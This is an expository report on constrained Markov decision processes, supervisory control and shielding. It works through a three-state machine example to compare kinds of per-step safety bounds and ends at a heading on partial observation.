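# Constrained Markov decision processes and probabilistic supervisory control: what they guarantee at each step

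## Controlled systems, Markov decision processes and the example used throughout

Constrained Markov decision processes and supervisory control are two mathematical frameworks for limiting the harm a system does while it operates. Each uses a model of the system to produce a rule that governs it step by step. In a constrained Markov decision process, the model contains probabilities, and the rule chooses actions that maximize reward while keeping the expected harm under a limit. Supervisory control in its original form uses neither probabilities nor rewards, and its rule forbids certain events at certain moments and allows the rest. Researchers later added probabilities to supervisory control, and a newer technique, shielding, draws on both frameworks. The systems include production lines, communication networks, road traffic, robots and drones.

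### The vocabulary

The *plant* is the system as it behaves without control, such as a bottling line or a network link. Its *state* is what one must know now to work out what can happen next, such as whether a machine is idle, working or down. Control theorists separate the plant sharply from its controller. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), concede that this separation can look artificial in computer applications, but they keep it because it makes it easier to state exactly how the controlled system should behave.

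A plant produces a series of *events*. A controller can prevent a *controllable* event, such as the start of a job or the sending of a packet, but not an *uncontrollable* one. Ramadge and Wonham's examples of uncontrollable events are the breakdown of a machine and the loss of a packet in a channel. Their smallest model is a machine with three states: idle, working and down. A job starts, and then either it finishes or the machine breaks down and someone repairs it. If the start is controllable and the breakdown is not, the only certain way to prevent breakdowns is to refuse every start.

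A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a model in which the current state and the chosen *action* determine the probabilities of the next state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone that flies over a grid of cells in a southwest wind. The actions are the four compass directions. In one cell, the action "north" takes the drone north with probability *p*, and with probability 1 − *p* the wind carries it northeast into a building. These probabilities don't depend on how the drone reached the cell, which is why the process is called "Markov". Formally, an MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward for each step.

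The *history* is the record of the run so far, usually the states visited and the actions taken. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) also includes the probability distribution from which the controller drew its action at each step. This makes it possible to calculate afterwards how much risk the controller took on, regardless of how lucky the draws were.

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action at each step. "Refuel when the warning light comes on" is a policy that needs only the current state, while "change the oil every third time you refuel" needs some history. A policy may also pick actions at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, allows all of these, whereas *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) allows only *stationary* policies, which may be random but depend only on the current state. The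 difference is worth checking when a theorem says that no policy meets some limit, because the theorem covers only the class of policies its author considered. For a plain MDP with discounted rewards, the class hardly matters, since some policy that ignores history and uses no randomness is optimal. With limits on harm, there may be no such optimal policy.

A *constrained MDP* adds one or more costs to the MDP, each with its own limit. In Zhao and colleagues' notation the problem is to choose a policy π that solves

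maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d for every cost C.

Here J(π) is the expected sum of rewards over the run, with later rewards counting for less, J_C(π) is the same sum for the cost C, and d is the limit on J_C(π). The blog post's example is a government that must hold back an epidemic while keeping the economy productive. Harm is one of many things C can measure. The formula limits the expected total cost but sets no separate limit for each step.

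A *supervisor* is a controller that only enables or disables controllable events. Formally, it maps the string of events so far to the set of events permitted next, which must include all the uncontrollable ones. The plant then settles which of the enabled events occurs, as Reniers and Cai (2024) point out in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* before they study supervisors with wider powers. Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a maze in which a cat and a mouse must never share a room. The supervisor can shut every door but one, but it cannot force either animal through a door. In their solution, once either animal leaves its starting room, the doors keep the other in its own.

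A *shield* is a run-time filter between a decision-maker and the plant. It checks each proposed action and replaces the ones it does not allow. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to learning agents (programs that find a good policy by trial and error) and credits an earlier paper by Bloem and others with inventing it. It describes two placements. A shield placed after the agent corrects an action if and only if it is unsafe. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. This second arrangement is very close to a supervisor, and Könighofer and colleagues count supervisory control among the techniques from which engineers derive shields. The first arrangement goes further than a classical supervisor can, because replacing an action means forcing another.

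### Where the two families come from

Ramadge and Wonham proposed supervisory control in 1982. Control engineers then had a mature theory for plants that obey differential equations, but little theory for plants that jump from state to state, such as factories and databases. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall that analysts of such systems relied on simulation, queueing models and hand-made designs with informal checks, and often did not clearly separate the controller from the plant. The new theory modelled both the plant and the requirement as finite-state machines. Ramadge and Wonham chose the word "supervisor" because "controller" conventionally meant something that forces.

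Disabling every controllable event often satisfies a requirement trivially, because almost nothing can then happen. Ramadge and Wonham therefore looked for the supervisor that leaves the plant as much freedom as the requirement allows, which they called *maximally permissive* or minimally restrictive. They also proved exactly when a supervisor for a given requirement exists, and papers such as *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) still build on that theorem. Computer scientists at the time found the finite-state machines trivial, and control engineers found them irrelevant. One anonymous reviewer declared that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". A third journal eventually accepted the main paper, which appeared in 1987.

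Supervisory control theory deliberately left out probability. Ramadge and Wonham worked with what they called a logical model, which lists the sequences of events that can occur and ignores their timing and likelihood. Their 1989 survey mentions that some supervisor problems can be recast as Markov decision problems with a worst-case criterion, but adds that this gives another way to compute and does little to illuminate the structure.

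That other family is older. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) traces MDPs to operations research in the late 1940s and the 1950s, where the typical problem was how much stock to hold over time. Books by Bellman (1957) and Howard (1960) did much to establish the subject, and by 1960 several authors had shown how to solve an MDP as a linear program, a form that later made it easy to add constraints. The standard book on the constrained version, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), treats a single controller with several objectives, which minimises one cost while keeping others below set levels. His examples come from queues and networks, where the operator wants high throughput but must limit delay and the share of lost traffic. Preventing accidents was one use of this mathematics, not the reason it was developed, which helps to explain why its natural guarantee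 concerns an average.

### The machine

This report uses the same small example for every method. A machine has three states, *normal*, *worn* and *harmed*, and starts in *normal*. "Doing harm" means moving into the *harmed* state, which could represent a spill or an injured operator. At each step the controller picks one of the actions available in the current state.

| State | Action | Reward | What happens next |
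|---|---|---|---|
| normal | run | 10 | worn with probability 0.5, otherwise normal |
| normal | slow | 4 | normal |
| worn | run | 10 | harmed with probability 0.05, otherwise worn |
| worn | repair | 0 | harmed with probability 0.001, otherwise normal |
| harmed | none | 0 | normal |

Running a machine in good order does no harm, but it may wear the machine. Leaving the worn state always carries some risk of harm, since even a repair goes wrong once in a thousand attempts. The reward for a step does not depend on its outcome, so a run that ends in harm still earns 10. Harm reduces the total reward only through the single idle step that follows. This loss is deliberately small, so maximizing reward alone gives very little incentive to avoid harm, and the limit on harm has to be set separately.

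In supervisory control terms, "run", "slow" and "repair" are controllable, and wear and harm are uncontrollable. A supervisor that only disables "run" in the worn state lets the operator choose between "run" and "slow" in the normal state, so many policies are compatible with it. In the worn state, only "repair" remains enabled. In the classical theory, that would not make the repair happen, but in this example the machine takes some action at every step, so enabling a single action forces the machine to take it.

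### Three simple policies

For this machine, one can calculate by hand a policy's long-run average reward per step and how often it does harm. Each time the machine returns to normal from one of the other two states, it is back where it started, and what happens next does not depend on the past. Call the stretch between two such returns a cycle. The cycles are independent repetitions of one another, so the long-run reward per step is the average reward in a cycle divided by the average length of a cycle, and the same holds for harm. The only other fact needed is that an event with probability *p* at each step takes 1/*p* steps to happen, on average.

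*Always slow.* The machine never leaves normal, so there are no cycles to count. It earns 4 at every step and does no harm.

Under *run then repair*, the controller runs the machine while it is normal and repairs it as soon as it is worn. Wear has probability 0.5 per step, so the machine stays normal for 2 steps on average and earns 20. The repair takes 1 step and earns nothing. One repair in a thousand does harm and takes an extra step, which adds 0.001 steps to the average. The cycle lasts 2 + 1 + 0.001 = 3.001 steps on average, so the reward per step is 20/3.001, or about 6.66, and the harm per step is 0.001/3.001, or about 0.00033.

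Under *always run*, the machine again spends 2 steps in normal and earns 20. It then keeps running while worn until it does harm, which at probability 0.05 per step takes 20 steps on average and earns another 200. One idle step follows. The full cycle averages 23 steps and a reward of 220, with exactly one harm. The reward per step is therefore about 9.57, and the harm rate is 1/23, or about 0.043. As a check, the machine is worn for 20 of the 23 steps, and 20/23 × 0.05 is also 1/23.

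| Policy | Average cycle | Reward per step | Harm per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| always slow | no cycle | 4 | 0 |
| run then repair | 3.001 steps | about 6.66 | about 0.00033 |
| always run | 23 steps | about 9.57 | about 0.043 |

Switching from "always run" to "run then repair" lowers the reward by about 2.9 per step and makes harm about 130 times rarer. Always going slow eliminates the remaining harm but lowers the reward by another 2.66.

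All of these figures depend on the numbers in the model. Könighofer and colleagues likewise say that a shield's guarantees hold only relative to its underlying model. If repairs actually go wrong once in a hundred attempts, "run then repair" does harm at a rate of 0.01/3.01, or about 0.0033 per step, which is ten times the calculated figure. No step of the calculation would have revealed the discrepancy.

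### Sound, complete, approximate

A method takes a model and a requirement and returns a controller or reports failure. A method is *sound* if every controller it returns meets the requirement. For this machine, a method that returns "always slow" whatever the limit on harm is sound, but the machine then earns less than half of what it could.

A *completeness theorem* is a proof that a method finds a satisfying controller whenever one exists, so if the method fails, there is none. Trying only the three policies above is not a complete method, because all three can fail when another controller would succeed. Suppose the requirement is a reward of at least 5 per step with harm of at most 0.00025 per step. All three policies fail, but a controller meets the requirement if it tosses a fair coin in the normal state to choose between "run" and "slow", and always repairs when worn. Wear then has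 probability 0.25 per step, so the machine spends on average 4 steps in normal at an average reward of 7, and the cycle lasts 5.001 steps on average. The reward is 28/5.001, or about 5.6 per step, and the harm is just under 0.0002 per step.

An *approximation bound* is a proven limit on how far a result may fall short of the requirement or of the optimum. It matters which of the two the bound applies to. If a policy meets the limit on harm and earns within 0.1 of the best possible reward, its owner loses a little money. But if the bound allows harm to exceed a limit of 0.00025 by 0.0001, the policy may do harm at a rate of 0.00035, and "run then repair" would pass by that standard.

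## Choosing what "safe at every step" should mean

The limit of 0.00025 harms per step in the last example applies to an average over an endless run. A policy can meet such a limit and still be certain to do harm at step 500, because a single harm doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps. Asking for safety "at every step" is presumably meant to rule that out. But the phrase can mean several requirements, and the same policy can score 0.00033 on one and 28% on another.

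### Five requirements

X_t is 1 if the plant is in a harmful state at time t and 0 otherwise. The machine stays in *harmed* for a single step, so its X_t also shows whether step t did harm. T is the number of steps in a run, d is the limit, E is expected value and P is probability.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Long-run bound | E[X_1 + … + X_T] ≤ d, or the same with later steps discounted, or with the long-run average in place of the sum |
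| Time-wise bound | P(X_t = 1) ≤ d for every t |
| One-step bound | P(X_t = 1 given h) ≤ d for every t and every possible history h before step t |
| Whole-run bound | P(X_t = 1 for at least one t from 1 to T) ≤ d |
| Exclusion | X_t = 0 for every t in every run that the model allows |

A long-run bound suits an operator for whom each harm adds to the total and a bad week is tolerable, as with lost packets on a network. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular formulations. Their mathematical reason is that expected harm has the same form as expected reward, so an algorithm can combine the two into a single reward and solve an ordinary MDP.

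The time-wise bound averages over everything that could have happened before time t, so it describes a fleet better than a single machine. If an owner starts 10,000 identical machines together, a time-wise bound of 0.001 keeps the expected number in the harmed state at any moment to at most ten, which is what a repair crew of fixed size needs to know. *Control Design for Markov Chains under Safety Constraints* (2012) describes a series of papers by Arapostathis and others on keeping the probability of each state between fixed limits at all times. *Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains* (2019) points out that checking the limits only at the start isn't enough, because the probabilities change over time. Under "always run", for example, the machine's probability of being in *harmed* is 0 at the start, 0.025 after two steps and about 0.04 after four.

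A one-step bound limits the risk at the next step after every history, including unlucky ones. Someone standing next to a worn machine wants this bound, because the good condition of the other machines doesn't protect them. The definition must also specify whether the history includes the controller's random choice of action. Suppose the limit is 0.002, and the risk for a worn machine is 0.05 if it runs and 0.001 if it is repaired. A controller that runs the machine with probability 0.02 and otherwise repairs it has a risk of 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00198, just inside the limit. But once the controller has chosen to run the machine, the risk is 0.05. To prevent this, the limit must apply to each action the controller may take, not to the average over its actions.

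The whole-run bound suits missions that a single harm would ruin. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) requires a probability of at least 1 − ζ that every state up to a chosen horizon is safe. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must keep its probability of hitting an obstacle during an episode below a threshold.

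Exclusion is for harms that are unacceptable at any probability and that the controller can prevent. In an example from Zhao and colleagues' survey, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface.

For the three simple policies, one can work out the smallest limit that each would meet:

| Policy | Long-run average | Time-wise | One-step | Whole-run, 1,000 steps | Exclusion |
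|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always slow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| run then repair | 0.00033 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | about 28% | no |
| always run | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.05 | almost 100% | no |

A supplier could truthfully advertise any of three probabilities of harm for "run then repair". After the worst history, which is any that ends with a worn machine, the probability of harm at the next step is 0.001, the chance that a repair goes wrong. At the worst time, step 2, it is 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005, because the machine is worn after step 1 with probability 0.5. Over 1,000 steps the policy makes about 333 repairs, so the probability of at least one harm is about 1 − 0.999^333, or 0.28.

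### Which requirement implies which

*A one-step bound implies a time-wise bound at the same level.* The probability of harm at time t is the average of the one-step risks over all histories, weighted by the probability of each history. If none of those risks exceeds d, their average doesn't either. The converse is false, since "run then repair" meets a time-wise bound of 0.0005 but not a one-step bound at that level.

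*If each step has a probability of harm of at most d, given no earlier harm, then a run of T steps has a probability of harm of at most 1 − (1 − d)^T.* The probability of getting through each step without harm, given no earlier harm, is at least 1 − d. The probability that the whole run is harmless is the product of these T probabilities, so it is at least (1 − d)^T.

*A time-wise bound d implies only a whole-run risk of at most T × d.* This follows from Boole's inequality (the union bound), which says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. When T × d is at most 1, no tighter bound follows from T and d alone. For example, a controller could draw a random number from 1 to 1,000 at the start of a 1,000-step run and do harm at exactly that step. The probability of harm is 0.001 at each time, but harm is certain to occur during the run.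 This controller violates a one-step bound of 0.001, because after 999 harmless steps the last step is certain to do harm.

The two formulas give these guarantees over 1,000 steps:

| Limit per step | Whole-run risk under a one-step bound | Whole-run risk under a time-wise bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | at most 63% | at most 100% |
| 0.0001 | at most 9.5% | at most 10% |
| 0.00001 | at most 1% | at most 1% |

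A limit of one in a thousand per step allows harm in almost two out of three runs of 1,000 steps. Keeping the risk for the whole run under 1% requires a limit of about 0.00001 per step with either bound. The two bounds differ noticeably only when T × d is large. Both can overstate the risk, because a policy may rarely reach its per-step limit. For "run then repair", the time-wise figure of 0.0005 gives an upper bound of 50%, while the true risk is 28%. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues make the same criticism of using a union bound to get from single steps to whole trajectories.

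A whole-run bound implies a time-wise bound at the same level, because any run with harm at time t contains harm. It does not imply a one-step bound. Suppose one run in a hundred leads to a state where harm is certain at the next step, and no other run contains harm. The whole-run risk is 0.01, but the one-step risk in that state is 1. In general, a whole-run bound d limits the one-step risk after a history h to d/P(h), which is useful only for likely histories.

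*Exclusion implies all the others with d = 0.* In a finite model the converse also holds, except for the long-run average. If some possible run contains harm, then harm has a positive probability at some step, which violates every limit of exactly zero except one on the long-run average. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact for systems without randomness. It counts 1 for each unsafe state and takes the discounted sum, which is zero exactly when the system is safe at all times.

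When a run has no end, keeping the whole-run risk below 100% requires some part of the plant where the controller can exclude harm. Without "slow", the machine must run while it is normal, so it wears sooner or later, and every step in the worn state has a risk of at least 0.001. Harm is then certain over unlimited time, so no whole-run limit below 100% is attainable. With "slow" available, the controller can make the whole-run risk as small as one likes by running for a while and then going slow for ever. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves a related result for continuous systems, that a positive probability of staying safe for ever is equivalent to *robust invariance*, which means that the system can stay inside a set of safe states whatever the disturbances.

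### What a long-run bound leaves open

A time-wise bound d keeps the long-run average at or below d, but a long-run average at or below d does not imply the time-wise bound. For example, suppose the controller runs at each of the first 1,000 steps, then repairs the machine and goes slow forever. The long-run average of harm is zero, even though the first 1,000 steps contain about 43 harms on average.

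A limit on the expected undiscounted total of harms over a fixed run is much stronger than a limit on the average. A run with any harm in it has a total of at least 1, so the probability of any harm is at most the expected total. Limiting the expected total to 0.01 thus keeps the whole-run risk at or below 1%. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, because the total includes repeated harms, while the whole-run risk depends only on whether any harm occurs.

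Discounting greatly weakens the conversion. Suppose the limit on the discounted total is 0.05 and the discount factor is 0.99. The term for time t is 0.99^t × P(X_t = 1), and it can't exceed the limit on the total, so P(X_t = 1) is at most 0.05/0.99^t. At time 100 this allows a risk of nearly 14%. From about step 299 the bound is above 1, so the requirement no longer limits the risk of harm at any single time.

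Mestres and colleagues work out how discounting affects the guarantee for the whole run. They aim for a whole-run risk of δ by allowing an average cost of δ/(T+1) at each of the T+1 time steps from 0 to T, with costs discounted by γ. Their proof gives a risk of at most δ × κ, where κ is the average of 1/γ^t over those steps. Without discounting, κ is 1 and the bound is δ, as intended. With γ = 0.99 and an intended risk of 5%, κ is about 1.7 for 100 time steps, which gives a bound of 8.6%. For 300 steps, κ is about 6.4 and the bound is 32%. For 1,000 steps, κ is about 2,300 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Dividing the allowed cost by κ restores the intended guarantee, but the stricter limit usually reduces reward.

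A limit on the probability of any violation during a run can also be converted exactly into a limit on an expected total by adding memory to the state. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) adds a variable that equals 1 only at the first violation. Its sum over the run is 1 if a violation occurs and 0 otherwise, so the expected sum is the probability of any violation. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) likewise turns a whole-run requirement into a constrained MDP with a larger state. The policy may then need to remember whether a violation has already occurred.

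Converting a limit on the total into limits on separate steps is harder. Wachi and colleagues prove that a limit on the expected total is equivalent to a limit on the expected cost at each step, but each limit in their proof is the expected remaining budget, which depends on the policy. Limits fixed in advance can't be equivalent to a limit on the total. For example, a total of 0.1 over two steps permits a risk of 0.1 in the first step and none in the second, or the reverse. Any fixed pair of limits that permits both also permits 0.1 in each step, for a total of 0.2. The conversion does work for a budget that no run may exceed, if the state includes the remaining budget and each step's cost must fit within it.

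A limit computed at the start has another weakness, even without discounting, because low risk in some histories can offset high risk in others. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a robot that reaches a narrow passage near people, where a low average risk at deployment is not enough. They require that after every possible history, the expected discounted cost still to come stays below a threshold θ(s) that depends on the current state s. If an action's cost is its probability of doing harm, the next action's probability of harm must also be below θ(s), because its cost is part of the sum.

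Under their requirement, the best policy may have to depend on earlier states as well as the current one. In their example, a process starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to a third state, where one action earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 from one starting state and 1 from the other. A policy that depends only on the current state must always forgo the reward, while one that also depends on the starting state can collect it half the time.

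### "State-wise" and "step-wise" in the literature

Readers can't tell from a paper's label which of these requirements its authors mean. Zhao and colleagues' survey defines a *state-wise constrained* MDP by a hard limit on the cost of every transition, C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ≤ w. This limit amounts to exclusion if a harmful transition costs 1, every other transition costs 0, and w is below 1.

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which has the same lead author, keeps the name and the symbol for the set of permitted policies but limits the *expected* cost of a transition. If harmful transitions cost 1 and all others cost 0, the expected cost is the probability of harm at that step, so the requirement weakens from exclusion to a time-wise bound. Because one constraint per step makes the problem grow almost with the cube of the run's length, the paper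 then limits the expected maximum cost over the run instead, and presents this as a rewriting of the same problem. But with costs of 0 and 1, the maximum is 1 exactly when the run contains harm, so its expected value is the whole-run risk. The controller that causes harm at one of 1,000 steps, picked at random, has a value of 0.001 on the first measure and 1 on the second. The second requirement is stricter, which a buyer may welcome, but it is not equivalent to the first.

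*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) uses "statewise" in a third sense. It limits the expected discounted cost from each initial state separately, excluding states from which no policy could meet the limit. This prevents a safe starting state from compensating for a dangerous one, but because the limit is a long-run bound, one moment of a run can still compensate for another.

Papers from 2026 also use "state-wise" in different senses. Zhang and colleagues use it to mean exclusion in their own problem statement, but they also apply it to earlier methods that limit the expected discounted cost from each state. Gan and Mandal's "state-wise threshold" limits all future cost. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) uses "state-wise" for definitions of harm that label single states as unsafe. It labels trajectories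 instead, on the grounds that a label on a single state can't capture a car's average speed over a stretch of time.

The term "step-wise" needs the same care. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) calls an action safe if its mean cost is within a threshold and every state it can lead to also has a safe action. If cost measures harm, a policy that takes only safe actions meets a one-step bound. However, the paper's learning algorithm may take unsafe actions while it learns. The paper bounds the sum of the excesses over the threshold, and steps below the threshold do not offset those above it. Individual steps can still break the one-step bound.

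### A procedure for choosing

1. Decide whether any probability of the harm is acceptable. If none is, ask for exclusion, and test whether the controller can achieve it before looking at anything else.
2. If some probability is acceptable, decide whom the limit protects. A mission that one harm would ruin needs a whole-run bound, and a person exposed at a particular moment needs a one-step bound. For a fleet observed at each moment, use a time-wise bound, and for a bill that someone pays at the end of the year, a long-run bound. Nothing prevents asking for two of them together.
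3. Fix the number of steps T, and convert the limit into a whole-run risk. If 0.001 per step looked fine but 63% per run does not, the limit is wrong.
4. For a long-run bound, avoid discounting harm if possible. Otherwise, calculate ln d / ln γ, the step after which the budget no longer limits the risk at any single time.
5. Write the requirement as a formula, including whether repeated harms count and whether the history contains the controller's coin tosses. Compare that formula with the one in the theorem, whatever the paper calls it.

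Suppose the machine's owner wants at most a 1% risk of any harm in 1,000 steps. "Run then repair" exceeds that limit, with a 28% risk, even though its long-run rate of harm is only 0.00033 per step. Ten repairs would stay within the limit, since 1 − 0.999^10 is just under 0.01. A controller that counts repairs could therefore run and repair ten times, which takes about 30 steps, and then go slow for the remaining 970. It earns about 4.08 per step, hardly more than "always slow".

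## Testing whether harm can be ruled out entirely

An engineer doesn't need to know any probabilities to test whether harm can be ruled out entirely, only which events can happen in each state and which of those the controller can prevent. For a given model, the procedure from classical supervisory control either returns the maximally permissive supervisor under which harm cannot occur or proves that no such supervisor exists.

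### The procedure

The procedure works on an *automaton*, a finite set of states with arrows between them. Each arrow stands for an event that can happen in one state and points to the state that follows. The engineer sorts the events into controllable and uncontrollable and lists the forbidden states. The engineer also *marks* the states in which a task is complete, because otherwise a supervisor could prevent harm by halting the plant. A controlled plant is *nonblocking* if it can still reach a marked state from every state it can enter.

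Cai (2024), in *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, gives the algorithm in essentially this form:

1. Remove the forbidden states.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state.
3. Remove every state from which the plant can no longer reach a marked state, and every state that it can no longer reach from the start.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they remove nothing more.

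If the starting state has been removed, no supervisor can rule out harm and keep the plant nonblocking. Otherwise, the supervisor disables each controllable event that leads from a remaining state to a removed one and leaves everything else enabled.

The repetition matters because removing one state can make it necessary to remove another. In one of Cai's examples, a warehouse robot must stay out of an area where people work. The procedure removes one state because an uncontrollable move leads from it into that area. The state before it then becomes a dead end, so the procedure removes that too. An even earlier state now has an uncontrollable move to a removed state. As a result, the supervisor has to stop the robot from taking its first step along that route, several moves before it could enter the area.

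A list of forbidden states can't express every requirement, though *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) notes that some control engineers like to state requirements in terms of the plant's states. Cai describes a printer whose owner wants to fix it after the first breakdown and sell it after the second. The broken printer is in the same state both times, so the supervisor must count breakdowns. The solution is to write the requirement as a second automaton that keeps this count, and combine it with the plant. Each state of the combination records the printer's condition and the count, and the procedure runs on the combination.

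### The machine, with and without failed repairs

In the Markov decision process for the machine, an action and its outcome make up a single step. A supervisor needs them as separate events, because it can prevent the action but not the outcome. This gives an automaton with seven states:

| State | Controllable events | Uncontrollable events |
|---|---|---|
| normal | run → running; slow → going slow | none |
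| running | none | fine → normal; wear → worn |
| going slow | none | fine → normal |
| worn | run → running worn; repair → under repair | none |
| running worn | none | fine → worn; harm → harmed |
| under repair | none | mended → normal; harm → harmed |
| harmed | none | reset → normal |

The forbidden state is *harmed* and the marked state is *normal*.

Suppose first that repairs never fail, so there is no arrow from *under repair* to *harmed*. Step 1 removes *harmed*, and step 2 removes *running worn*. The worn state stays because the supervisor can disable "run" there and "repair" leads safely back to normal. Every remaining state can reach *normal*, so the procedure stops. The resulting supervisor disables only "run" in the worn state. An operator who always runs the machine while it is normal earns 20 per 3-step cycle, or about 6.67 per step.

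If a repair can fail with probability 0.001, as in the original example, step 2 removes *under repair* along with *running worn*. Both events available in the worn state now lead to removed states. The supervisor would have to disable both, which would stop the machine, so step 3 removes *worn* as a dead end. The second round also removes *running*, because wear leads from it to *worn* and the supervisor can't prevent wear. Only *normal* and *going slow* are left. The supervisor disables "run" in the normal state, and the reward falls to 4 per step.

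Without step 3, the procedure would have stopped a round earlier. The resulting supervisor would let the machine run until it wears and then keep it idle in the worn state forever, which also rules out harm. An owner who doesn't mind an idle machine could accept that, but the machine in this example has to take some action at every step.

The result would change if the owner had one more action, replacing a worn machine with a new one in one step, at no reward and with no risk. The procedure would then keep the worn state, and the reward would return to 6.67. So when the procedure removes too much, the removed states are worth checking one by one, since each dead end among them shows where the plant lacks a safe way out.

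### The existence theorem

The procedure's guarantee is a theorem about strings of events. Let L be the set of all strings the plant can produce from its start, and L_m the set of those that end in a marked state. A *behaviour* K is any set of strings from L, and pre(K) is the set of all beginnings of strings in K, including the complete strings. K is *closed* if pre(K) = K.

A behaviour K is *controllable* if no uncontrollable event can take the plant out of pre(K). In symbols, for every string s and every uncontrollable event u:

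if s is in pre(K) and su is in L, then su is in pre(K).

For example, a behaviour in which the machine runs but never wears is not controllable, because wear can follow "run" and no supervisor can prevent it.

For a nonblocking plant and a nonempty K, Ramadge and Wonham state two results:

- There is a supervisor under which the plant produces exactly the strings in K if and only if K is closed and controllable.
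- If K contains only strings from L_m, there is a supervisor that keeps the plant nonblocking and under which the completed strings are exactly those in K, if and only if K is controllable and K = pre(K) ∩ L_m.

The first result has a short proof. Suppose K is closed and controllable. After each string in K, let the supervisor disable only the controllable events that would lead out of K. Uncontrollable events can't lead out of K because K is controllable, so the plant stays inside it. The plant can also produce every string in K, since the supervisor never disables an event that would keep it inside. Conversely, suppose some supervisor makes the plant produce exactly K. Then K is closed, because the plant produces the beginning of a string before the rest. And if an uncontrollable event u is possible after a string s in K, the supervisor can't disable it, so the plant can produce su, which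 must therefore be in K.

The extra condition in the second result, K = pre(K) ∩ L_m, requires K to include every completed string that is a prefix of a string in K. It is needed because a supervisor can change which events happen but not which states of the plant count as complete. Suppose the plant counts as complete after each job, but the owner wants it to count as complete only after every second job. The supervisor has to allow the first job to reach the second, and the plant already counts as complete after the first. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) points out that the condition is unnecessary if the supervisor also decides what counts as complete.

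### Why there is a greatest safe behaviour

Someone who wants to exclude harm usually has a set E of acceptable strings in mind rather than a particular behaviour K, and any controllable behaviour inside E would do. Ramadge and Wonham's founding paper, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, reduced the question of whether a supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable behaviour inside E. It isn't obvious that a largest one exists, since there could be several behaviours that can't be enlarged, each allowing something that the others forbid.

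*A union of controllable behaviours is controllable*, which rules this out. Take two controllable behaviours, K₁ and K₂, and let s be the beginning of some string in their union. Then s is the beginning of a string in K₁ or in K₂. Suppose it is K₁. If an uncontrollable event u is possible after s, then su is in pre(K₁), because K₁ is controllable. Since pre(K₁) is part of pre(K₁ ∪ K₂), su is also in pre(K₁ ∪ K₂). The same argument works for K₂ and for any number of behaviours, even infinitely many.

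The union of all the controllable behaviours inside E is itself controllable and lies inside E, so it is the greatest such behaviour. The literature calls it the *supremal controllable sublanguage* of E. Unions also preserve the condition on completed strings, so there is a greatest behaviour that meets both conditions. If that behaviour is empty, no nonblocking supervisor can keep the plant's completed strings inside E. If it isn't, the supervisor that produces it is maximally permissive.

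Cai's printer example illustrates the union. This time the requirement is at most one breakdown. Breakdowns are uncontrollable and can happen whenever the printer is working. One way to comply is never to fix the broken printer, so the owner can only sell it. Another is to fix it but never sell it or start it again. The union lets the owner either sell the broken printer or fix it, and the supervisor disables only a new start after the fix.

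*A Topological Approach for Computing Supremal Sublanguages for Some Language Equations* (2021) compares such greatest solutions with the interior of a set in topology, which is the union of all the open sets inside it. Reniers and Cai prove that the argument from unions still holds when the supervisor may force certain events as well as disable them. The argument fails when the limit on risk is above zero, because combining two policies that each stay within the limit can exceed it.

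The union argument proves that a greatest behaviour exists but gives no way to compute it, since there may be infinitely many behaviours to combine. Wonham and Ramadge's *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* describes it as the greatest *fixed point* of an operation Ω, meaning the largest behaviour that Ω leaves unchanged. For a behaviour J, Ω(J) consists of the strings of E along which no uncontrollable event, at any point, leads out of pre(J). The computation starts with K₀ = E and applies Ω repeatedly, giving K₁ = Ω(K₀), K₂ = Ω(K₁) and so on. For finite automata, the sequence reaches the greatest behaviour after finitely many rounds and then stops changing. The procedure above does the same calculation on an automaton by removing states.

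The procedure removes only states that every nonblocking supervisor must avoid to rule out harm. Such a supervisor must keep the plant out of forbidden states and out of any state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a forbidden one, because that event might follow. It must also keep the plant out of any state whose only routes to a marked state pass through removed states, because the plant could never reach a marked state from there. The same reasoning applies in every later round. The procedure's supervisor only keeps the plant out of the removed states, so it is no more restrictive than necessary.

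### When the supervisor can't observe everything

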